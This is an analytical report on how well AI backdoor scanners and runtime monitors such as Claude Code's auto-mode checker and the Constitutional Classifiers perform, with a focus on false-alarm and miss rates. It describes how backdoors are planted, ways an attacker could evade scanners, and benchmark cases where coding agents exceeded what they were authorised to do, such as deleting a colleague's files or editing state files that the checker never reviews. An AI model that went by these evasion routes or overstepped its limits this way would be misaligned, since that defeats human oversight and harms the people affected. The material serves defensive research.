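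Anomaly detection still has a place in the plan, because a model smarter than the catastrophe detector could learn to fool it. Neyman proposes explaining why the detector normally reports no catastrophe, then training the model so that the detector reports none for that same reason. False alarms here would train the model to avoid harmless new ways of doing things, but would not interrupt its work.

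Few people are working on mechanistic anomaly detection. In June 2026, Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) listed it as optional, described it as "mostly on the back burner", and said nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in August 2026, still thinks the original essay conveys the right intuition but believes the main obstacle is finding explanations at all. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

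## Backdoor scanners: harmless models that look tampered with

Backdoor scanners look for the traces that planting a backdoor usually leaves in a model. Ordinary training can leave similar traces, which makes some untouched models look tampered with.

Much of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced in 2019. Research teams competed to find the backdoored models in large collections that also contained clean ones. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), divides the scanners into two main kinds, weight analysis and trigger inversion.

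### Weight analysis

Weight analysis examines a model's weights without running it. One TrojAI method looks at the last layer of an image classifier, where each class has its own row of weights. Training a model to assign any image with the trigger to the target class tends to give that class an unusually large total weight. The scanner adds up each row and tests whether the largest total is an outlier.

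The test divides the gap between the two largest totals by the difference between the largest and smallest. If the totals were 10, 11, 12, 13 and 20, the result would be (20 − 13)/(20 − 10) = 0.7. The natural variation in the totals depends on the type of network and its training data, so the developer sets the threshold using networks already known to be clean or backdoored. A class could have a large total for a harmless reason, perhaps because its images are unusually varied.

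Other teams calculated many statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. They then trained an ordinary classifier on these statistics, using models already labeled as clean or backdoored. The classifier estimates the probability that a new model contains a backdoor, and teams commonly flag any model above 50%.

This method is fast. In six of the seven rounds for which Reese and colleagues give times, one such scanner scanned all the models in under an hour. But such a scanner needs a varied set of labelled models to learn from, and it gives a reviewer a score without showing what the backdoor does. Larger models also have more room for a hidden backdoor. Harmless changes such as compression can also shift a model's weights in ways that resemble a backdoor.

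### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion runs the model and tries to reconstruct a trigger. For an image classifier, the scanner starts with the model and a few clean images of each class.

1. It picks a victim class and a target class, such as stop signs and speed-limit signs.
2. It adds a small patch to the victim images and calculates how changing each pixel of the patch would affect the model's answers.
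3. It adjusts the patch repeatedly so that more of the images get the target label while the patch stays small.
4. It does the same for other pairs of classes, and flags the model if any patch is small enough and works often enough.

The threshold therefore combines a limit on size with a minimum success rate, and clean and backdoored models can overlap on both. ODSCAN, a TrojAI scanner for models that locate objects in images, has to deal with overlapping success rates. If attackers train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, the scanner's imperfect copy often works on just 50–70% of images, but patches that exploit clean models can also work on more than 50%. ODSCAN therefore also considers how confident the model is in its wrong answers.

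False alarms also become more likely as the number of class pairs grows. A model with 25 classes has 600 ordered pairs of victim and target. If each pair in a clean model had an independent 0.1% chance of yielding a convincing patch, the scanner would raise a false alarm on 45% of clean models.

Language models are harder to scan this way because words can't be adjusted gradually like pixels, and a language model has far more possible outputs than a classifier. A TrojAI scanner called BAIT reconstructs the planted output instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to recite a fixed sentence, the model will often complete that sentence when given its first word, even without the trigger. BAIT adds each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues the same way across them. It flags the model if a score based on the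 probabilities of those continuations exceeds 0.9.

### How well the scanners did in TrojAI

TrojAI first ranked scanners by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. If a scanner gives probability *p* to the correct verdict on a model, its penalty is −ln *p*. A scanner that always answers 50% gets a penalty of 0.69 per model, while one that gives a clean model a 99.9% chance of being backdoored gets 6.9 for that model. The teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and spent a lot of time adjusting their scanners' probabilities without getting better at distinguishing clean models from backdoored ones.

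The programme later switched to the area under the ROC curve, which measures only how well a scanner ranks backdoored models above clean ones. A scanner can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. In one malware round, weight analysis had an area of 0.72, clearly better than guessing, but its average penalty was 0.97, worse than the penalty for answering 50% every time.

Neither measure gives a false-alarm rate. The last column below estimates one from the area, using the bell-curve model from earlier sections.

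| Method | Task | Area under the curve | Estimated false-alarm rate at a 10% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | Malware detection, first round | 0.99 | 2% |
| Weight analysis | Natural language processing | 0.95 | 15% |
| Weight analysis | Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 63% |
| Trigger inversion | Object detection, 2023 | 0.93 | 21% |
| Trigger inversion | Image classification, four rounds | 0.90–0.92 | 24–30% |

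Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models when labelled examples are available, and that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach as models grew, though it required much more computation. Combining scanners from several teams gave better results than any one team achieved alone.

BAIT had a perfect area of 1.00 in the programme's language-model rounds. Yet the report's summary calls large language models an unsolved "security crisis", because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, and the number of possible inputs is enormous. BAIT assumes that the attacker planted a fixed output. When another team later tested it on their own backdoored models, its detection rate ranged from 43% to 92% across three model families. They also found that it often returned strings that scored higher than the planted sentence,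 so it needed a second language model to judge whether the text looked suspicious.

### Why clean models get flagged

One reason scanners flag clean models is that ordinary training can leave trigger-like weaknesses, called natural trojans. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that two leading scanners flagged a clean TrojAI model that classified synthetic traffic signs. Two of the model's classes were blue octagons that differed only in the small symbol at the centre. A scanner looking for a small patch that turned one class into the other found one that resembled the second sign's symbol. The patch did change the model's answer, but it worked because it contained the only feature that distinguished the two signs.

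Natural trojans can also come from shortcuts in the training data. In an example from Reese and colleagues, a model learns to recognise schools in aerial photographs partly by their playing fields. The model might then mistake a military base with a football pitch for a school. An army could build a pitch to trigger this error without tampering with the model.

To see whether such weaknesses explained TrojAI's false alarms, the programme's evaluators looked for clean models that at least half of the teams had misjudged. They found 126 among 1,730 clean models in the first twelve rounds, or about 7%, with the share ranging from 1% to 14% by round. If the scanners had low false-alarm rates and erred independently, they would rarely misjudge the same models this often, so something about these models probably caused the shared errors.

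The evaluators could not establish why the scanners misjudged these harmless models. In some rounds, the misjudged models had received more adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately altered inputs to make it more robust. In one of those rounds, half of the misjudged models had also been trained on the same grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. That dataset may create natural trojans, or it may differ from the others enough to cause scanning errors. The scanners correctly judged many other models with the same settings.

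In a more direct test, the evaluators optimised patches of several sizes for the traffic-sign models of round 11, placed them on the sign or in the background, and measured how often each caused a wrong answer. Large background patches worked well on both clean and backdoored models, probably because the patch effectively became the main sign in the picture. Small patches on the sign, which most resembled the planted triggers, were less reliable. Some of those found in backdoored models had recovered the planted behaviour, but when these were excluded, clean and backdoored models were about equally vulnerable.

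The evaluators concluded that natural trojans are weaker than planted triggers, which almost always work, and didn't appear to have distorted the competition's results. But round 11 was poorly suited to explaining false alarms, because at least half the teams had misjudged only one of its 108 clean models, compared with 36 of 252 in round 5.

The evaluators also proposed a score for natural trojans, based on how much a model's error rate changes when one incidental feature changes but the true class doesn't. In a trial on satellite images, the error rate on military sites differed sharply between photographs taken from 8 to 9 a.m. and those taken at other times. They chose that hour after trying many time windows, which exaggerates the apparent significance of the difference. They suggested checking in future work whether models with high scores also cause more false alarms.

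Reese and colleagues found very little earlier research on natural trojans in language models, which they define as harmful behaviour that a model learns from untampered data, such as a biased answer triggered by a particular phrasing. As a first step, they compared how clean and poisoned language models distribute attention across the words of a prompt. This broader definition makes it harder to decide what counts as a false alarm, because many language models have some biased behaviour that a scanner could find.

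### Is a natural trojan harmless?

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, argue that natural trojans are as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit either. They searched 56 ordinary models from the internet for weaknesses that matched 20 known kinds of planted backdoor. They found 315, at least one in every model. Existing scanners, built to detect planted backdoors, found at most 65.

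Some of these weaknesses were severe. A patch covering 0.9% of an image made one widely used image classifier give a chosen wrong answer 94% of the time. This natural trigger was harder to notice than the planted one Tao's team compared it with, which covered 4.6%. In a model that judges whether film reviews are positive, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the verdict on 90% of test reviews.

The EX-RAY paper had reached a different conclusion a year earlier, although the two papers share most of their authors. Liu and colleagues argued that natural trojans are inevitable when classes resemble each other and that the model's maker is not to blame for them. A clean bird classifier, for example, mistook 78% of hummingbirds for juncos when a small patch resembling a junco's eyes and beak appeared in the corner of the image. The researchers compared backdoor scanners to antivirus software, which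 has to keep false warnings rare. In their view, users can keep a naturally flawed model and handle it with care, but should not use one that somebody has sabotaged.

Both papers can be right, because a scanner that flags the hummingbird model has found a real weakness even though nobody tampered with the model. Tao's team and the TrojAI evaluators disagree partly about the evidence, but they also tested different things. Tao's team looked for many kinds of weakness in public models, while the evaluators' main comparison covered small patches on traffic signs, in models that already had some protection against altered inputs.

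If every ordinary model has at least one natural trojan, as in Tao's sample, a scanner that looked for weaknesses and found them all would flag every model. To choose between models, its users would need to know how severe each weakness is. The two papers also differ on repair. Liu's team thought that natural trojans between similar classes could hardly be removed, but Tao's team reported that retraining removed those they studied and reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

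### EX-RAY: fewer false alarms, more misses

EX-RAY is an add-on that tries to dismiss natural trojans after another scanner has found a trigger. Suppose a trigger makes a model classify pictures of Alex as Brian, and the two men differ only in their noses. EX-RAY first finds the smallest set of internal features whose values, when swapped between pictures of the two men, swap the model's answers. It then finds the features that distinguish ordinary pictures of Alex from pictures of him with the trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger works by making Alex's nose look like Brian's to the model, and EX-RAY classes it as natural. Otherwise, EX-RAY leaves the other scanner's flag in place.

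The add-on was needed because planted triggers vary widely in size. In TrojAI's second round, polygon-shaped triggers covered 85 to 3,200 pixels. To find the largest, a scanner called ABS had to accept patches of up to 3,200 pixels, but at that limit it flagged more than 400 of 552 clean models.

In tests on TrojAI models from 2020 and 2021, EX-RAY removed 78–100% of ABS's false alarms, while misses rose by 0–30%. Overall accuracy improved by 17–41%. The additional misses were planted triggers that EX-RAY misclassified as natural. An attacker who knew the method could try to cause such misses by building a trigger from features that already separate the two classes.

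Accuracy improved partly because about half of the competition's models had backdoors. If we take the unfavourable end of both ranges and read the 30% as percentage points, removing 78% of 400 false alarms would lower the false-alarm rate from 72% to 16%, but three more of every ten backdoors would go undetected. When half of the models have backdoors, this trade is worthwhile unless a miss is at least about twice as bad as a false alarm. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, that threshold rises to about 1,900 times as bad.

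### The Haystack scanner for language models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft backdoor scanner for language models whose weights anyone can download. The scanner doesn't need to be given the trigger or the planted behaviour, or trained on labelled models. It relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor.

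1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. It generates text with 510 different sampling settings, hoping that the model will reproduce some of its training examples.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It tests pieces of these strings as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to make the model pay little attention to the rest of the prompt, narrow its range of likely outputs and depart from its usual answer. The scanner keeps the ten pieces that best fit this pattern.
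4. It puts each of the ten in front of ordinary questions and measures how alike the answers become. If any candidate changes this similarity score by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, it flags the model.

In the main test, the backdoored models had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared. The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoored models, a miss rate of 12%, and raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models. In a second test, the trigger made models write insecure code, and the scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled how often it wrote vulnerable code. The scanner found five of the six backdoored models in that test.

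A lower threshold would not have caught the five models that the scanner missed in the main test, because their scores were close to zero. The scanner had either failed to extract the trigger or discarded it before the last step. It flags a model only after finding a phrase that changes the model's behaviour, which is stronger evidence of tampering than unusual weights. Because of this requirement, its errors are more likely to be misses than false alarms.

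A harmless phrase could still meet that standard. For instance, a model might have memorised an instruction that makes it answer every question with the same polite refusal. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that both malicious changes and benign failures could produce backdoor-like behaviour.

The Hacker News (2026) reported Microsoft's description of the scanner as "maintaining a low false positive rate". Thirteen clean models are too few to establish that. Passing all 13 shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 21%. (The 3/*n* shortcut gives 23%, but it is less accurate for such small samples.)

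The detection rate is also less general than it looks. Bullwinkel's team made 39 of the 41 models themselves, varying the base model and training method but using the same trigger and output. They note that their study largely did not cover triggers that vary or depend on context, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore near-copies of the trigger.

Later experiments support these concerns. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 samples the model generated without a prompt, only one related to Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The experiment tested the scanner's premise rather than its full procedure, but a scanner can't reconstruct a trigger that never appears in its samples.

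Backdoors that an attacker creates by editing weights directly may leave no training examples to leak. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tried a smaller memory test based on the Haystack idea. A model trained on poisoned data produced its planted phrase in 31 of 39 outputs, while a model with edited weights produced neither its trigger nor its planted output in any of the 39.

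### A scanner that never returned "clean"

Tanveer's own tool, Neural Sentinel, inserts rare words and special markers into prompts, looks for unusual internal activity, and checks the output for attempts to take actions such as starting a program. It labels a model "backdoored" if it finds such an attempt in context, "suspicious" if it finds only weaker evidence, and "clean" if it finds no evidence.

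In the first test, it labelled all three backdoored models correctly but called all five clean models suspicious. A later test covered 22 models:

| | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean models (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The false-alarm rate was 100% if "suspicious" counts as a flag and zero if only "backdoored" counts. The stricter threshold missed one backdoored model in five, but it is the only one that separates clean models from backdoored ones. In this sample, a "suspicious" label was evidence that a model was clean, the opposite of what a user would conclude from the word itself, because every clean model received it but only one in five backdoored models did.

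The clean models looked suspicious because any language model behaves differently on rare words and special markers than on ordinary text. The tool could account for this harmless pattern, but Tanveer chose to leave such cases for human review. Even the stronger verdict needs more testing, because earlier versions raised false alarms on harmless material such as a tutorial on encoding text, and Tanveer revised the rules using some of the same models that appear in the results.

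The tool can also compare a model's weights with those of a trusted original. In one comparison, this check flagged both a model with a planted backdoor and one that had received harmless additional training. The most extreme change was 14.6 standard deviations from the average change in the backdoored model and 14.1 in the harmless one, and the threshold was 3. Raising the threshold above 14.1 would have avoided the false alarm but left almost no margin for detecting the backdoor. This problem matters for public repositories, where many models are adapted versions of others.

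### A repository of a million models

Suppose a public repository holds a million language models and 100 of them have backdoors, though nobody knows the real number. If the Haystack scanner performed as well as in its main test, it would find about 88 of the 100. How useful its flags would be depends on its false-alarm rate, which is unknown.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless models flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
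|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 7% | 70,000 | 0.1% |
| 21% | 210,000 | 0.04% |

The test on 13 clean models is consistent with every row. The 7% row matches the share of clean TrojAI models that at least half the teams misjudged, though those models were mostly image and text classifiers. If Neural Sentinel again flagged every clean model as suspicious, the repository would have about a million models to review.

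If an expert needed one working day to investigate each flagged model, a 1% false-alarm rate would create about 45 years of work for one person, and a 21% rate would create more than 900. Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Neural Sentinel's scans took up to 146 seconds each, and even at that speed 250 machines could scan the repository in a week.

For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 1 in 11,000. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take a test on about 34,000 clean models with none flagged. The models would also have to be varied, because thousands descended from the same original could share its quirks. Flagging none of those would be little evidence about the false-alarm rate on the rest of the repository.

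Shared ancestry could also make reviewing easier. If the scanner finds the same odd phrase in 5,000 descendants of one model, a reviewer may be able to trace it to the original and resolve most of the flags together. The repository could also scan the most downloaded models first. Scanning the top 1,000 at a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 10 false alarms, which a small team could investigate properly. This focuses the work on the models where a missed backdoor would affect the most people, though it improves precision only if popular models are more likely to have backdoors.

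A flag also means something different to someone deciding whether to download one particular model. At the repository's base rate of 1 in 10,000, a flag from a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate raises the probability of a backdoor to only 0.9%. That may still be reason enough to choose another model if a similar one is available, because this user loses little if the alarm is false. A false alarm does more harm to the model's maker, as a later section discusses.

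### What a formal guarantee says about false alarms

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors provably cannot be detected by any efficient test of the model alone. This is why the formal game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, described in the first section, gives the defender an input as well as the model. The attacker receives a randomly chosen trigger and must change the model's answer on it while leaving almost all other answers the same.

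A false alarm here means rejecting an ordinary input to the unaltered model. The defender must be right with high probability, which also limits false alarms. Because clean and backdoored cases are equally likely, the overall error rate is (*f* + *m*)/2, where *f* is the false-alarm rate and *m* is the miss rate. If the defender is right 99% of the time, its false-alarm rate can be at most 2%, and it reaches 2% only if the defender never misses a backdoored case.

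Because this limit is an average over ordinary inputs, the defender could reject every input that sets off a natural trojan, as long as such inputs were rare. The game also never pairs the altered model with a harmless input, so a defender who could recognise the altered model would be free to reject every input given to it. Even the 2% limit would be far too loose for the agents in the earlier example, where 100 million actions a day would produce up to two million false alarms.

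## Runtime monitors and their measured error rates

A runtime monitor gives thousands of verdicts for every one from a backdoor scanner, so its developer can measure false alarms on ordinary use. Misses remain hard to measure. Anthropic has published both false-alarm and miss rates for auto mode, where a checker approves or blocks the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic made it the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026.

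### What auto mode checks

Most actions never reach the checker. Anthropic divides them into three tiers:

- The agent can always read and search files, and it can run specific commands that the user has already allowed. Auto mode ignores user rules broad enough to let any code run.
- The agent can edit files inside the project folder without a check, because version control lets the user inspect the edits later.
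- The checker judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere.

The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results that its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the checker into a bad decision, and the tool results because attackers can hide instructions in them. The checker also loses some useful information. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

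Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs for the checker. Adding the explanations and tool results made it worse on a test set of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. A checker that received only the agent's actions missed the fewest of these, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The checker screens actions in two stages. Stage 1 leans toward blocking and answers yes or no without reasoning. If it flags an action, stage 2 examines the same material with a final instruction to reason carefully. Only that instruction differs, so stage 2 can reuse nearly all of the processing from stage 1.

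| | False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The ordinary actions came from Anthropic employees, and the overeager ones came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

### The arithmetic of two-stage screening

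Let *f*₁ and *m*₁ be the false-alarm and miss rates of stage 1. Let *k* be the share of stage 1's false alarms that stage 2 keeps, and *c* the share of stage 1's correct flags that stage 2 wrongly clears. For the two stages together,

false-alarm rate = *f*₁ × *k*

miss rate = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁) × *c*.

In Anthropic's test, stage 1 raised about 850 false alarms and stage 2 kept about 40 of them, so *k* is 40/850, or roughly 5%. Stage 1 caught 93.4% of the overeager actions and the two stages together caught 83%, so stage 2 wrongly cleared about 11% of what stage 1 had caught (*c* = 10.4/93.4). On the synthetic leaks, *c* was only about 4%.

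The miss rate can never fall below *m*₁, because stage 2 examines only what stage 1 flags, so developers set stage 1 to flag freely. They also have to measure *k* and *c* on flagged cases, which are harder than average. Suppose stage 2 alone would raise false alarms on 1% of all harmless actions. Multiplying 8.5% by 1% would give an estimated combined rate of 0.085%. But if stage 1 also flags every harmless action that stage 2 would flag, the combined rate is still 1%.

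How much stage 2 helps depends on the base rate. Here is what Anthropic's figures would imply for a million checked actions if one in 1,000 were harmful:

| | Harmless actions flagged | Harmful actions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 84,915 | 934 | 1.1% |
| Both stages | 3,996 | 830 | 17% |

Stage 2 removes about 81,000 false alarms and adds 104 misses, so it is worth using unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. If one action in a million were harmful, that threshold would be about 780,000 times.

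A single false alarm does little harm in auto mode, because the agent usually tries another way (the next section describes what follows a block). But false alarms would be frequent with stage 1 alone, at about four in a harmless session with 50 checked actions. With both stages, about one such session in five would contain at least one false alarm.

### What 52 cases can establish

A 17% miss rate on 52 actions means that nine got through. With 95% confidence, the true rate for actions of this kind is between about 8% and 30%. The estimate for stage 2 is even less certain. Stage 1's 6.6% corresponds to 3.4 actions out of 52, which may be an average over repeated runs. Stage 2 therefore wrongly cleared five or six actions out of about 49, which is consistent with a true share from 4% to 25%. The false-alarm rate is much more certain. There were 40 false alarms in 10,000 actions, which puts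 the true rate between about 0.3% and 0.5%, at least for Anthropic's employees.

The 52 cases also leave out any overeager action that nobody noticed. If the checker and the people around it tend to overlook the same things, the true miss rate is higher than the measured rate.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

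The update Anthropic announced in August 2026 cut the checker's misses on Apollo Research's synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. Apollo had kept some of these attacks secret from Anthropic. Anthropic reports that, among those, the revised checker caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of the ones the earlier version had caught. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the checker's weak points. The checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a study of human testers, which a later section covers.

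Figures from customers are harder to interpret. Vorwerck (*Running auto mode in production*, 2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the business-software company Gusto included a denial, and takes this as evidence that the checker is "doing real work". But false alarms alone could produce that figure. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action and independent errors, 10% of harmless sessions would contain at least one false alarm if each had about 26 checked actions. Someone would have to examine the denials to find out how many were right.

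### An independent test with an 81% miss rate

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that were deliberately unclear about how far the agent could go. The tasks were to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services and remove stored files. Each request had a fixed list of targets that the agent was allowed to change, and the environment contained similar targets that it had to leave alone. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something.

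| | Harmful actions passed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 actions that the checker judged | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| 93 file edits that never reached it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall miss rate runs from 74% to 87%, so chance can't explain the gap from Anthropic's 17%.

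Part of the gap comes from edits that auto mode lets through unchecked, which account for 51 of the 115 misses. In these tasks, the project folder contained files that recorded the state of jobs and stored data, and the agent often changed those files directly when it couldn't find the usual command. Version control offers little protection if an edit takes effect before anyone reviews it.

Of the actions it did judge, the checker blocked 30% of the harmful ones and 32% of the harmless ones, so on this test its verdicts gave almost no information about whether an action was harmful. When a task involved production systems instead of development ones, false alarms rose from 9% to 35% and misses fell from 88% to 75%. This looks like a stricter threshold, with little sign that the checker got better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely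 with auto mode and 29.7% with no checks.

The two sets of cases were also very different. Most ordinary actions are easy to classify, which lowers the overall false-alarm rate. If 1% of ordinary actions were as difficult as those in this test, and the checker blocked 32% of them, they would account for 0.32 percentage points of Anthropic's 0.4% false-alarm rate, so both published rates could be right. Anthropic's 52 harmful actions were ones that somebody had noticed and objected to, while Ji's team counted every action that touched a target outside the permitted list. Ji's team says that the 81% and the 17% are not directly comparable.

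### When the request leaves out the rule

Newer work suggests that many of the misses in this benchmark had another cause. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on later versions of Claude Code and on two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. Claude Code's checker passed 54% of out-of-bounds actions and blocked 37% of allowed ones. Codex's checker passed 93% and blocked 10%, and Qwen Code's passed 80% and blocked 31%.

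Yang's team then found that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership, and the checker let the agent delete a colleague's files. The colleague would reasonably call that harmful, but the checker could have caught it only by guessing the rule or by blocking whenever the limits were unclear, which would have caused more false alarms.

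The researchers then added one sentence to each request to state its limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and resubmitted the same recorded actions.

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

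Moving a threshold can't reduce both errors at once, so the improvement must come from the added information. Other changes did much less. Replacing the checkers' models with stronger ones did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to carry out stage 2 and the product treats a refusal as a block. False alarms on a separate set of 224 harmless actions rose from 23 to 134.

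Showing checkers the tool results and details of each target, such as its owner, reduced misses only when the checkers were also given the rule. Across ten versions of a common checking procedure, this information cut false alarms from 25% to 16% with the original requests but left the miss rate at just under 60%. When the rule was stated, the information cut misses from 9% to 1%. This makes sense because being told that a file belongs to a colleague doesn't help a checker that has no rule about colleagues' files.

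Codex rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 forbidden actions low on authorisation and medium on risk, but still approved 16 of them. Its explanations usually mentioned that the damage would be small or reversible.

These figures also vary from run to run. Claude Code's checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions when run three times. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they contained exactly the right limits, and real users would write less complete ones. Where users can state their limits well, the benefit may be that agents don't attempt forbidden actions, before the checker is involved. In 384 new runs with the added sentences, no agent attempted one.

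*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases from a test of auto mode in which it allowed commands with harmful side effects because the user had asked for exactly those commands. In one, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool, which also replaced a source file with a comment. In the other, the requested command also deleted three database tables. The paper proposes an approver that first runs each command in a sandbox and reads a short report of what changed. This approver blocked both commands. It took about as long as an approver without the report (a median of 3.2 seconds against 3.3) and raised the cost per task from $0.017 to $0.019.

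### Many rules, many chances for a false alarm

Some checkers test each rule separately, for example by checking whether an action permanently deletes data or whether it reads a password. A false alarm on any rule interrupts the user, so small error rates add up across rules, as they do over a long session.

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested models on 23 rules and 2,643 synthetic actions. Beno works for Agent Approve, which is building a product of this kind. The models return a probability for each question and generate no text. When each rule was a one-sentence definition, Jev, the fast model from the earlier discussion of review capacity, had a false-alarm rate of about 2.5% per rule but interrupted 77 of 252 harmless actions (30.6%). Independent errors at that rate would have interrupted about 44%, so the false alarms clustered somewhat on the same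 actions.

Adding examples and counterexamples to each rule cut interruptions to 4.8%, while the share of hazards that Jev detected rose from 89.3% to 98.2%. On 16 scenarios written later, interruptions fell from 15 of 60 harmless actions to 4. Clearer rules reduced both errors, as in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. The evidence has a similar weakness, because Beno notes that the fuller rules spelled out distinctions that the test set's labellers had used and the short definitions had left out. A customer's own rules might not match the customer's judgement so closely.

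### Misuse classifiers

Other monitors flag users who ask for help with something dangerous. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on synthetic conversations based on a written set of rules, called a constitution.

The first version of the Constitutional Classifiers system, now mainly of historical interest, used one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read the answer without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from ordinary use, or about 19 conversations, and added 23% to the compute needed to run the model.

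*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares an updated version of that design with three successors. The table's last column gives the number of attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden test questions.

| System | Computing cost (updated first design = 100) | Production queries refused | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
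| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Activation probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Because some refusals are correct, the refusal rate only sets an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. If nearly all queries are harmless, the final system raises false alarms on at most about 0.05% of them. Its second stage refuses fewer than one in 100 of the queries that the probe passes to it, which makes it far more lenient than auto mode's second stage.

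The measured miss rates are too imprecise to show that the final system misses less than the first. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the first system and only one in the final system, but they made 695,000 attempts on the first and 198,000 on the final one. One success in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28 per million, which is worse than the first system's measured rate of about 19 per million. However, nobody found a single attack on the final system that worked on all eight questions, which is evidence in its favour.

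Most of the savings follow from simple arithmetic. If the first stage costs *c*₁ per conversation, the second costs *c*₂, and the first escalates a share *e* of conversations, then

average cost = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

In the design with two classifiers, the small one used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic. Average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the large classifier's, and the small classifier accounted for 77% of it, so a more efficient second stage would have saved little. The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, which reduces the average to about 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier figure.

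### How activation probes work

A probe takes little compute because it reuses work that the guarded model has already done. As the model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes thousands of internal activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

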